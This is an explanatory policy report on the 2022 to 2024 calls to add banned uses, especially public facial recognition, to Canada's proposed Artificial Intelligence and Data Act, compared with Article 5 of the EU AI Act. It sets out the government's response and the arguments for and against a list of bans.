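# Proposals to ban certain AI uses in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

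## Canada's 2022 bill and the European list of banned uses

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on the commercial use of artificial intelligence. The federal government tabled it on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, which also contained a new private-sector privacy law, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), and a tribunal for privacy cases. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It did not ban any specific use of AI outright, and between 2022 and 2024 civil-liberties groups and researchers asked Parliament to add a list of banned uses, with biometric identification in public places as the leading example. The bill never became law. It was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, according to the official record,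 *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (Parliament of Canada, 2022).

The obvious model for a Canadian list was Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain practices outright. Canada's bill had no such list, and it also differed from the EU act in other ways, some of which matter for what a Canadian ban could have done.

### How AIDA would have worked

The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) ran to 41 sections and left much to later regulations. Its main duties fell on anyone who designed, developed or made available an AI system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Section 3(1) exempted every government institution under the federal Privacy Act, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Section 3(2) exempted any product, service or activity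 under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals-intelligence agency. Cabinet could add other federal or provincial bodies to this list by regulation. Because section 3(2) applied to the product or activity itself, a private firm's system also fell outside AIDA while the military or an intelligence service controlled it.

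The bill required a company first to determine whether its system was high-impact (section 7). No company could have done this in June 2022, because the bill defined the term only by reference to criteria in regulations that did not yet exist. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) later proposed listing classes of use in the Act instead. A company with a high-impact system had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (section 8) and check that those measures worked (section 9). It also had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if the system's use caused or was likely to cause "material harm" (sections 10 to 12).

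Much therefore depended on the meaning of "harm". Section 5 limited it to three kinds of harm to individuals: physical or psychological injury, damage to property, and economic loss. The bill defined "biased output" separately, roughly as unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act protects, such as race or sex. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a neutral guide for parliamentarians, pointed out that AIDA also used "serious harm" and "material harm" without defining either.

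A shopping mall might use cameras that identify every visitor by face, which injures nobody and costs the visitors no money. Section 8 would have required the mall's owner to mitigate risks only if the system could cause psychological harm or did worse on some racial groups than on others. AIDA's list of harms did not include loss of anonymity or harm to a group or the public at large. The CPPA would have dealt with privacy separately, through rules on consent and a requirement that a reasonable person would find the purpose appropriate, but that requirement would have been applied case by case and was not part of AIDA.

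On paper, the minister had considerable powers, including demanding records, ordering an audit at the company's expense and ordering changes in response to the audit. The strongest power, in section 17, let the minister order anyone responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or offering it, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a serious risk of imminent harm". This was the closest the regulatory part of AIDA came to a ban, but it applied to one system at a time and only in such urgent cases. By default, the minister was the Minister of Industry, whose department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had written the bill. The minister could appoint an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help with enforcement, who would have been an official of the same department.

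### The prohibitions AIDA did contain

AIDA did include some prohibitions. One of its two purposes, set out in section 4, was to prohibit certain conduct that may result in serious harm, and Part 2 created criminal offences for this. The law firm Gowling WLG distinguished three tracks of enforcement: administrative penalties, prosecution for regulatory offences (such as ignoring the duties in sections 6 to 12), and "true criminal offences". Only the criminal offences prohibited conduct, and they carried the heaviest penalties. A company could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater, and an individual could be imprisoned for up to five years less a day.

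Under section 39(a), a prosecutor would have had to prove three things. First, the accused made an AI system available for use without lawful excuse. Second, the accused knew that its use would probably cause someone serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or was reckless about that, which in criminal law means seeing the risk and going ahead anyway. Third, the use did cause such harm or damage. Section 39(b) was even narrower because it required intent to defraud the public and to cause an individual substantial economic loss, and the loss had to occur.

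A ban on a kind of use does not require the regulator to prove intent or harm. If a law forbids emotion recognition in workplaces, the regulator only has to establish that an employer ran such a system in a workplace. Good intentions may lower the fine, but they do not make the system lawful, and the regulator can act before any employee is harmed. An advantage of the section 39 offence is that its drafters did not have to predict which uses should be banned, as the drafters of a list must. It applied to any AI system, high-impact or not, including kinds that nobody had thought of in 2022.

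Section 38 came closer to a use ban because it did not require harm. It made it an offence to possess or use personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. It would not have covered training face recognition on photographs taken without consent unless a provincial statute made collecting them a crime. A company that collected faces without consent would have faced a penalty under the CPPA, the privacy half of the bill, but the collection would not by itself have been a federal crime. Charland and colleagues list the CPPA provisions whose breach was an offence, and the consent rule, section 15, is not among them.

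### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its AI law in April 2021, fourteen months before AIDA. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, listed four proposed bans: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, social scoring, and live biometric identification by police in public. Slides circulated in the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, called the first three bans "absolute" and described the whole list as deliberately narrow to avoid hindering innovation. The police ban had exceptions from the start, which The Next Web found "rather vague".

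The list then doubled. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, names the EU's data-protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now among those who spoke up for fundamental rights during the negotiations. The final Regulation, dated 13 June 2024, has eight bans in *Article 5*, paragraph 1:

| Practice | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Law as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
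| (a) Manipulation | Subliminal techniques that may cause physical or psychological harm | Also purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; the harm must be significant |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerability | Age or disability | Also social or economic situation |
| (c) Social scoring | Public authorities only | Anyone, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
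| (d) Predicting crime | No ban | Rating a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits |
| (e) Scraping faces | No ban | Untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV to build or expand face-recognition databases |
| (f) Emotion recognition | No ban | Workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | No ban | Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or belief, sex life or sexual orientation |
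| (h) Real-time remote biometric identification | Law enforcement in public places, with exceptions | The same, with tighter exceptions |

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, well before most of the Act's other duties. The maximum fine rose during the negotiations, from a proposed €30 million or 6% of global revenue to €35 million or 7%. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act was the first law anywhere to set "red lines" for AI, which had previously come mostly from soft law or self-regulation. The bans still need interpreting. Two days after they took effect, the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment.

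### What the biometric bans cover

Half of the eight bans concern faces and bodies, and each covers less than its short name suggests. The ban on emotion recognition protects employees and students, so it does not cover a shop that reads its customers' moods. The ban on categorisation exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and allows some sorting of biometric data by law enforcement, according to *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision.

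People most often misread the ban on live identification. Point (h) forbids the *use* of *real-time* *remote* biometric identification in *publicly accessible* spaces for *law enforcement*, and each italicized term narrows the ban. The definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the current Act. A remote system identifies people by comparing them with a database, without their taking part and typically from a distance. This excludes the one-to-one check that unlocks a phone. "Real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a little, but the Act treats a search through last week's footage as high-risk and allows it under conditions. A publicly accessible space may be privately owned, like a mall or a stadium. The purpose must be law enforcement, by the authorities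 or on their behalf. A mall that scans faces for its own commercial reasons does not breach point (h), though European data-protection law may well prohibit it.

Police may still use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
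- to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years (the 2021 proposal had three).

Each member state decides whether to allow these exceptions. In states that do, police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for.

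The AI Act, like AIDA, leaves out defence and national security. AIDA's exclusion depended on who controlled the system, while the European one depends on the system's purpose. It covers systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A defence ministry that lent its cameras to ordinary policing would be subject to the Act. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary of the Commission's guidance, notes that the Commission insists on reading these exclusions narrowly.

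Because AIDA covered companies and point (h) of the European list is about police, copying point (h) word for word into the Canadian bill would have banned almost nothing, except perhaps a contractor running live identification for a police force. A Canadian ban that covered malls and stadiums had to go further than Europe's, and one that covered the federal police needed either a different scope for AIDA or a different statute.

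### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since added two bans to Article 5, bringing the total to ten. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, such as "nudification" apps. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Finland objected that adding prohibited practices could complicate and delay the legislation and make the law less predictable (Council of the European Union, 2026). Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

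These bans are designed differently from the older ones. A provider breaks the law if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. The Regulation's suggested measures include refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. So a general image generator is legal with good filters and banned without them. The ban applies to users only if they set out to make the material. *Chapter II*, a page on an independent reference site for the Act, describes Article 5 as admitting "no compliance route", with no consent or documentation that could make a banned practice lawful. That is accurate for emotion recognition at work, outside its medical and safety exception, but too strong for nudification, where consent is part of the definition and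 a provider's safeguards can determine whether its system is legal.

The amendment also supports the case for offences like AIDA's. The EU left nudification off its list in 2021 and 2024, and had to legislate again. Section 39 might have reached the worst sellers of nudification apps without an amendment, since it covered serious psychological harm to an individual. But it would have applied only after a victim had suffered that harm, and a prosecutor would have had to prove what the seller knew.

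### Mitigation and prohibition

Charland and colleagues observed in July 2022 that both laws take a risk-based approach. The AI Act has a tier of "high-risk" systems with duties much like AIDA's. Unlike the AI Act, AIDA had no category of commercial use that was illegal no matter how carefully a company managed it.

Under a duty to mitigate, a company may run a system but must decide how to limit its risks. The company first weighs benefit against risk for each system, and the regulator checks its judgement. Under a prohibition, the legislature does this weighing in advance and decides whether anyone may run the system at all. A prohibition is quicker to enforce and harder to dispute, but an operator's good reason for running the system counts only if the law already contains an exception for it, which is why point (h) contains so many exceptions.

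If the mall's software misreads darker-skinned faces, a duty to mitigate biased output requires the owner to reduce the error rate. The cameras then identify everyone equally well, which addresses the complaint about discrimination but also makes the surveillance more complete. The duty should largely satisfy people who worry about the cameras' mistakes, but those who object to strangers being identified as they walk past will want a rule that forbids the owner from switching the cameras on.

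## The calls for bans, 2022 to 2024

Calls for Canada to ban some uses of AI began before AIDA. They grew mainly out of two facial recognition cases, one involving the police and the other shopping malls.

### Clearview AI and Cadillac Fairview

Clearview AI, an American company, copied about three billion photographs of faces from social networks and other websites. Police officers could submit a picture of an unknown person, and the software searched the collection for the same face. In February 2021 the federal Privacy Commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had broken Canada's private-sector privacy law by collecting the photographs without consent and for inappropriate purposes.

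The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 and used them until the company left Canada in July 2020. *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2022 report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI), records that the force had no policy on such purchases and that nobody checked beforehand whether the software complied with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. RCMP officials said that the software had helped in three investigations, two to identify victims and one to find a fugitive abroad. The Privacy Commissioner could connect only 6% of the force's searches with identifying victims, and the force had not accounted for about 85%. An RCMP director general told the committee that in those searches officers were testing the software on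 themselves and on celebrities.

The shopping mall operator Cadillac Fairview collected five million photographs of shoppers without their consent and used facial recognition software to analyse their age and gender. *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* (Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv, 2023), written on behalf of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), cited this case alongside Clearview.

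For anyone drafting a ban, though, the two cases are quite different. Clearview identified people, while Cadillac Fairview sorted them by age and gender and did not need their names. The EU's ban on scraping faces would have covered Clearview, but nothing in Article 5 would have covered Cadillac Fairview, because its ban on biometric categorisation does not include age or gender.

Canadian regulators had condemned Clearview under existing law, which suggests that weak enforcement was at least as much of a problem as the lack of a ban. Brenda McPhail, then at the CCLA, told ETHI that the federal commissioner had no enforcement powers and that a moratorium would give the government time to fix this.

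### The 2022 study of facial recognition

ETHI voted unanimously in December 2021 to study facial recognition and heard 33 witnesses over nine meetings. Most stakeholders recommended a moratorium, especially on police use, until Parliament had written suitable rules. Fewer asked for permanent bans, and they disagreed on what to ban. McPhail wanted to ban every use for mass surveillance. Esha Bhandari, an American civil-liberties lawyer, wanted to ban all use by governments and police. Mustafa Farooq of the National Council of Canadian Muslims wanted to ban real-time recognition at airports and borders. Daniel Therrien, the Privacy Commissioner at the time, opposed a complete moratorium but wanted a law that set out prohibited as well as permitted uses.

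Tamir Israel, a lawyer at the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), testified on 16 June 2022, a few hours after the government tabled Bill C-27. He mainly asked for a moratorium on police and national-security uses and on new uses at the border. If Parliament would not agree, he wanted the Criminal Code to limit police use to investigations of serious crimes. He added that a permanent ban on live biometric recognition by police in public spaces "would also be beneficial". This was close to the European ban, without its exceptions, but he proposed it as an addition to the moratorium.

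The committee's recommendation 18, which Citizen Lab's *A Good Start* reproduces, called for a federal moratorium on the use of facial recognition by federal police and Canadian industries, except with judicial authorisation or "in confirmed consultation with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner". The chair, Pat Kelly, said in *Sixth Report of the Standing Committee on Access to Information* that all four parties had agreed to the report's 19 recommendations.

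Recommendation 18 went further than the European ban on live identification because it covered businesses, but it was weaker in other ways. A mall owner who had consulted the commissioner could arguably have switched the cameras on despite the commissioner's objections, because consultation does not require approval. The recommendation also did not cover city police forces such as Toronto's, which already compared crime-scene images with its mugshot database. CTV News' *MPs call for tight federal restriction on use of facial recognition technology* reported that the committee also asked for a lasting framework on "uses, prohibitions, oversight and privacy".

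### What the submissions on AIDA asked for

Another committee, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), studied Bill C-27 itself. The most ambitious request for bans came early, from researchers at Toronto Metropolitan, McGill and Princeton universities. In November 2022 Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, asked for prohibitions on three things:

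- processing biometric data by automated means to identify individuals uniquely, "especially in public settings", with very limited exceptions at most;
- systems that exploit vulnerable groups because of their age or disability;
- social scoring by public authorities that leads to unjustified bad treatment.

The biometric ban went well beyond Europe's, covering private as well as public places, companies as well as police, and recorded as well as live video. Read literally, it might even have covered the face check that unlocks a phone, so a drafter would have had to clarify its scope. The other two bans followed the European Commission's 2021 proposal closely. Because AIDA exempted the state, a ban on social scoring by the state would have achieved little without another of the report's recommendations, that AIDA apply to all government institutions. Tessono and colleagues left the wording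 of all three bans to the bill's drafters, who were to work with experts on human rights and algorithms.

The CCLA's submission of 12 September 2023 made 23 recommendations, and only the fifteenth concerned banned uses. In that recommendation, Konikoff and colleagues proposed adding "unacceptable systems" to AIDA's definitions, along with categories for lower-impact systems, "consistent with the EU's AI Act". They explained that the EU prohibits unacceptable systems, so they clearly meant a ban. But defining these systems would not have banned them, and none of the 23 recommendations proposed a rule prohibiting them.

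In their October 2023 paper *Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, Brandusescu and Sieber instead wanted an AI act to state that the government "reserves the authority to ban or decommission an AI system", and gave facial recognition as an example. Parliament would not have banned anything itself, but would have given a minister or regulator the power to do so later, which they might never have used.

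In November, The Dais, a Toronto think tank, made the most explicit request to INDU for a list of prohibitions. Its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), written with a McGill University research centre after a roundtable of more than 30 people, proposed "explicit prohibitions" on designing, developing or using systems that cause unacceptable risks to individuals and communities. It took its examples, on vulnerable groups and social scoring, from Tessono and colleagues. It also argued that systems that infer a person's state of mind from biometric data should be prohibited rather than classed as high-impact, which was the minister's plan.

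Ana Brandusescu appeared before INDU on 7 December 2023, at its 102nd meeting. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), her opening statement made three recommendations: a redraft of AIDA outside ISED, rights for workers, and real public participation. The redraft was meant to "prevent the use of harmful technologies", but she did not ask for a specific ban until near the end of the meeting. When a member asked about the role of private companies in public governance, she replied, "Facial recognition technologies should be banned." She did not distinguish live from recorded images, or identification from the unlocking of phones. This was the broadest request to INDU described here, and she did not develop it into a proposal.

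The last of these requests, *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), is dated 1 March 2024. It was written on behalf of three organisations (OpenMedia, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group and the Privacy & Access Council of Canada) and six individuals. They still wanted Parliament to remove AIDA from Bill C-27, but in case it refused, they drafted replacement text on subjects such as public consultation, human rights and an independent commissioner. They did not draft an amendment for a ban, but their list of "outstanding issues" included the need for an outright prohibition of "unacceptable risk" uses such as facial recognition in public places.

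They made only one suggestion about how to impose a ban. Section 14(1) of the minister's proposed amendments would have let the AI and Data Commissioner decide whether a system was high-impact, and they suggested extending it so that the commissioner could also declare a use unacceptable. Such declarations would have been quicker to update than a list in the statute, but the decision would have been left to an official of ISED, which also promoted the AI industry. The same group wanted the commissioner to answer to Parliament instead.

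No one seems to have drafted statutory wording for a ban. The recommendations of Tessono and colleagues, the CCLA and the Dais contain none, and neither do the amendments of Balsillie and colleagues. This was a weakness, because the three submissions that cited the EU's ban on live identification in 2023 and 2024 all omitted that it applies only to law enforcement. If a member of Parliament had copied Article 5 on their advice, the ban would not have covered shopping malls.

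The number of documents also makes the campaign look broader than it was. Christelle Tessono, who led the 2022 report, and McPhail, who spoke for the CCLA that year, both attended the Dais roundtable and signed the 2024 package.

### Requests that stopped short of a ban

Many critics of AIDA wanted it withdrawn and did not ask for bans on particular uses. An open letter from 19 organisations and 26 individuals asked the minister to take AIDA out of Bill C-27, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Critics say Artificial Intelligence and Data Act needs to focus more*. Many of the witnesses who appeared before INDU on 2 November 2023 also mainly wanted AIDA withdrawn. Withdrawal would not have banned any uses, though some of these critics hoped for a stronger bill later.

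Others wanted stricter rules. The Right2YourFace coalition, which campaigns on facial recognition, asked for the technology to be classed as high-impact, which would have left it legal under conditions. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund wanted AIDA to cover police and border agencies so that they would have to assess and mitigate risks. CIPPIC, the clinic where Tamir Israel had worked, wanted the act to cover the public sector and define "high-impact", and called for an independent regulator. Its requests did not include the ban he had proposed. Tessono told INDU at its 111th meeting that the regulator should be able to "prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall" systems, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But she meant systems that broke the law's other requirements, so a system that met them could have stayed in use.

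Bianca Wylie, a specialist in digital governance who testified alongside Brandusescu, rejected sorting AI systems by risk. She told INDU that harm is "always contextual" and that legislators cannot know in advance how people will use a tool. This is a stronger objection to banning a technology in every context than to a rule like the EU's on emotion recognition at work, which names the context as well as the technology.

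### The arguments for a ban

The central argument for bans was that some harms cannot be mitigated. Proponents said face recognition harms people even when it works. Because safeguards only stop it from going wrong, they argued, the law had to forbid its use.

Much of the evidence before ETHI concerned errors. Israel told the committee that even top-rated algorithms could produce false matches 120 times as often for Native American women as for white men. But error rates can fall. Nestor Maslej of Stanford University testified that leading algorithms had error rates of roughly 20% to 50% on certain test datasets in 2017, and that by 2021 none exceeded 3%. Errors are therefore a reason for accuracy standards, or for a moratorium until the software improves, rather than for a permanent ban. McPhail gave a better reason for a permanent ban, which was that accurate software might be more dangerous,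 because police already focus disproportionately on the groups that less accurate software misidentified.

The claim about safeguards is only partly right. A law can also restrict whom the police may look for, for which crimes and on whose authority, as the exceptions in Article 5 do. But it cannot keep bystanders from being scanned, because a live camera has to scan every face in a crowd to find one. The argument is therefore strong for live identification, though it still depends on whether anonymity in public matters more than finding suspects and missing children. It is much weaker for a search that compares one crime-scene photograph with a mugshot database, because a judge can review the request before anyone runs it.

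The Dais called the use of software to read emotions pseudoscience. If that is right, mitigation will not help, because faces do not reveal what the software is supposed to measure. Either a ban or a rule requiring sellers to first prove that their product works would solve the problem, and the rule would not require Parliament to decide the science.

Consent gives a better argument against commercial use. Private-sector privacy law relies heavily on consent, which requires that people know about the collection and can refuse it. Israel pointed out that face recognition works at a distance and without the subject's participation. A shopper can hardly refuse it except by staying away. Bill C-27 would not have closed this gap. Konikoff and colleagues objected that section 18(3) of the CPPA let companies skip consent where they claimed a legitimate interest.

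This does not show that AIDA needed a list of bans. Israel wanted privacy law to require express consent for biometric information in every context. A mall cannot get express consent from everyone who walks past a camera, so this rule would have ended the practice while still letting customers sign up for face recognition that scans only volunteers. It would probably also have stopped Cadillac Fairview, which a ban on identification would not have done. The argument has little bearing on the police, who rely on legal powers and do not usually ask suspects for consent.

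A third argument was that AIDA missed harm to groups because its definition of harm covered only individuals. Erica Ifill, an economist and journalist, complained to INDU that the definition was too "individualized", according to openparliament.ca. The Dais gave the example of racial profiling, which can be hard to prove in a single case and visible only across a population. AIDA's separate rule on biased output covered some of this, but it was also about the treatment of individuals.

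The criticism is accurate, but its natural remedy is a wider definition of harm, which the CCLA and the Dais both proposed. Companies would then have had to assess and mitigate group harm like any other harm. The criticism supports a ban only where the harm is so diffuse that even a regulator with data on the whole population could not show it in time to act.

Critics also argued that companies should not judge their own risks. Under AIDA, a company classified its own system and could choose its own auditor. Tessono and colleagues cited a two-year study of environmental audits, which found that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, who supported passing an AI law quickly, also told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that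 industry should not both write and mark its own test.

This is a good argument for independent assessors, which the CCLA requested in recommendation 18 of its own submission. It does little to support a ban, because companies would still assess themselves. A company would have to decide whether the ban covers its product, and it would have more reason to decide that it doesn't, because otherwise it would have to abandon the product.

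Finally, advocates warned that Canada could become a "dumping ground" for practices that other countries had banned. The worry was reasonable, because the EU's list stops companies from selling or using certain systems in Europe but not from selling them elsewhere. Unlike the arguments about groups and auditors, this one supports a list of bans, specifically one that matches Europe's. But it was a prediction, since the European bans were not yet in force and nobody in 2023 could point to a company that had moved its business to Canada to escape them. In the Canadian case that everyone cited, Clearview had instead left the country, in July 2020, while regulators were investigating it under an ordinary privacy law.

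## The government's answer and the case against bans

In its main statements on AIDA in 2023, the government neither accepted nor rejected a list of banned uses. It put most of the uses that worried the advocates into the high-impact category, which allowed companies to continue them under conditions. Business groups and others outside government made most of the arguments against bans, and they often opposed AIDA altogether.

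### The companion document

In March 2023, ISED set out its thinking in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The document named four groups of systems "of interest": those that screen people for jobs or services, those that use biometric data to identify people or infer things about them, those that influence behaviour at scale, and those critical to health and safety. The biometric group included "identifying a person remotely", the practice that advocates most wanted to ban. ISED accepted that such systems could significantly affect people's mental health and autonomy.

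ISED planned to consider whether people could reasonably opt out of a system when deciding if it was high-impact. This is close to the advocates' argument about consent. Under AIDA, though, people's inability to opt out would only have given the company more duties. ISED suggested that designers start by assessing the risks and "deciding whether the use of AI is appropriate", which also left it to the company to decide whether to go ahead.

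ISED proposed to prohibit outright only the conduct covered by AIDA's three criminal offences, such as knowingly training a system on personal information from a data breach. It promised to focus on education and voluntary compliance in the first years and expected the law to take effect at least two years after Parliament passed it. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called ISED's paper an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms of the bill.

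### Seven classes of high-impact system

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told INDU on 26 September 2023 that he would amend the bill to define classes of high-impact systems. He sent the committee's chair a summary of the proposed changes on 3 October, according to the law firm DWW's *Innovation, Science and Industry Minister Champagne summarizes proposed changes to Bill C-27*. Opposition members wanted the legal wording, and the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 089* (2023) shows that they spent well over an hour of the 17 October meeting on this while the officials who had come to testify waited. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, complained that witnesses would be commenting on provisions the government had already decided to change.

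The CCLA testified on 2 November, before the wording for AIDA arrived on 28 November. It told the committee that police and shopping malls often collect biometric information without people's awareness or consent (House of Commons, 2023).

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed a schedule of seven classes. The last column of this table shows which of the EU's eight original bans, adopted in 2024, overlap with each class.

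| Class | Uses covered | Overlapping bans in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment | Hiring, pay, promotion, training, dismissal | Emotion recognition at work |
| 2. Services | Whether a person gets a service, of what type, at what cost and how soon | Some social scoring |
| 3. Biometrics | Identifying people, except to authenticate them with their consent; assessing behaviour or state of mind | Live identification by police; emotion recognition at work and in education |
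| 4. Online content | Moderating and ranking content | Possibly harmful manipulation |
| 5. Health | Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | None |
| 6. Courts | Decisions by courts and tribunals about a party to a case | Possibly some crime prediction |
| 7. Policing | Helping a peace officer to enforce the law | Live identification; predicting crime from profiling alone |

European law bans employers from using software to read workers' emotions, but Canada's Act would have allowed it as a class 3 system, subject to a set of duties. Anyone putting such a system on the market would first have had to assess its adverse impacts, mitigate the risks of harm and biased output, test whether the mitigation worked, and build in features for human oversight. The operator would then have had to keep people in charge of the system and publish a description of how it was used. If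 the system seriously harmed someone, or the safeguards against serious harm failed, the operator would have had to shut it down until better safeguards were in place.

These duties were more detailed than those in the original bill, but they required a company to mitigate only harm and biased output, even though it had to assess adverse impacts in general. The amendments also kept the bill's narrow definition of harm. A mall owner could therefore have recorded in the assessment that shoppers would lose their anonymity without having to do anything about it.

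The minister would also have gained a new power to order a company to stop offering or running a system if there was no way to bring the company into compliance. This improved on the original power to stop a system, which applied only to imminent harm. It still would not have worked as a ban, because the minister could not have used it against a company that complied with its duties.

Cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes of high-impact systems by regulation, after considering their effects on society, individuals and human rights, and whether another law already regulated them adequately. It could therefore have made a new use high-impact without going back to Parliament, but it could not have banned one.

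In March, ISED had been interested in biometric systems that predict people's "characteristics, psychology, or behaviours". The November text of class 3 covered behaviour and state of mind but not characteristics. As worded, it did not cover a camera that guesses a shopper's age and sex, because such a camera neither identifies anyone nor assesses their behaviour or state of mind.

### What Champagne told the committee

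Nobody asked Champagne about banned uses on 26 September, and he did not raise the subject. He came closest when a Liberal member asked him to explain why he preferred a framework to a "prescriptive" act. According to the House of Commons transcript, he replied that Canada's chief science adviser had compared AI to human cloning. Humanity had decided not to clone people, he said, and AI also needed boundaries and "a line that should not be crossed".

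Cloning is an odd example to use in defence of a bill without a list of bans, because nobody proposed letting companies clone people as long as they assessed and mitigated the risks. But Champagne did not say which uses of AI were unacceptable or whether AIDA should name them, so his remark does not establish a position on Article 5.

In the guide that accompanied the November amendments, the minister answered several requests from critics, including calls for AIDA to cover the government's own use of AI. He did not mention the requests to ban certain uses or give a reason for leaving bans out.

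### Would a list go out of date?

Champagne's general argument for a framework also works as an argument against a list of bans. He warned INDU that a very prescriptive law might be obsolete within five years, while Parliament gets a chance to update such laws perhaps once a decade. His model was the existing private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which he thought had lasted 20 years because it relied on principles. He pointed to ChatGPT, which had appeared after he introduced AIDA, as a reason to expect more surprises. *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*, on openparliament.ca, records him saying in his opening statement that the government had deliberately designed a flexible bill.

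Europe's experience partly supports him, since the EU had to amend Article 5 in 2026 to deal with nudification apps. But its older bans kept working in the meantime, so a list that misses new dangers still covers old ones that a law without a list would leave out. The more serious risk is that a ban will eventually cover a harmless product. Drafters can reduce that risk by banning a use rather than a technique, as the EU did with emotion recognition at work, because the practice stays the same whatever software the employer buys.

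The November amendments also weakened the argument. Champagne had proposed a list of specific high-impact uses that cabinet could change by regulation, and a similar schedule of prohibited uses would have been just as flexible.

It would also have given still more power to the government of the day. In her opening statement on 7 December (House of Commons, 2023), Brandusescu criticised the bill for centralising power in ISED, which both promoted and regulated AI. She compared ISED to agencies that have both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Someone who accepts this criticism should want Parliament to write the bans itself, even though the list would then change more slowly.

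### Trading partners and the cost of compliance

Champagne wanted Canadian companies to be able to sell abroad without following a different set of rules in each country. He told INDU that AIDA's definitions matched the EU's and that "interoperability is essential". The November amendments brought the bill closer to European law on the definition of an AI system, when duties begin and systems that a company substantially modifies, but not on prohibitions.

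This looks inconsistent, because a firm that sells in both markets has to obey Article 5 anyway. The government did have one good excuse, which was that the EU institutions were still negotiating in the autumn of 2023, so Canada would have been copying a draft. Matching Europe's list would also have done nothing to align Canada with the United States, which had no federal equivalent of Article 5 and where many Canadian AI firms do business.

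The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued the point about trade further in March 2024. Its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* argued that the Canadian classes were far broader than Europe's. Under class 2, a family-run phone repair shop that used AI to decide which customers to serve first, based on which spare parts were in stock, would have had a high-impact system, like an insurer that used AI to price life insurance. ITIF cited an EU estimate that compliance for one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000, and calculated that this would cut the profit of a firm with a turnover of €10 million by 40%.

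ITIF wanted Parliament to start again and did not discuss a list of bans. Its figures are a better argument against AIDA's approach than against a list. Under a duty to mitigate, the repair shop would have to document and test its scheduling software, but a ban on live face recognition would cost it nothing. The cost of a ban falls almost entirely on the few firms that sell or use the banned product. A ban is much worse for them than paperwork, but they are the firms the legislature means to stop.

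### Useful applications

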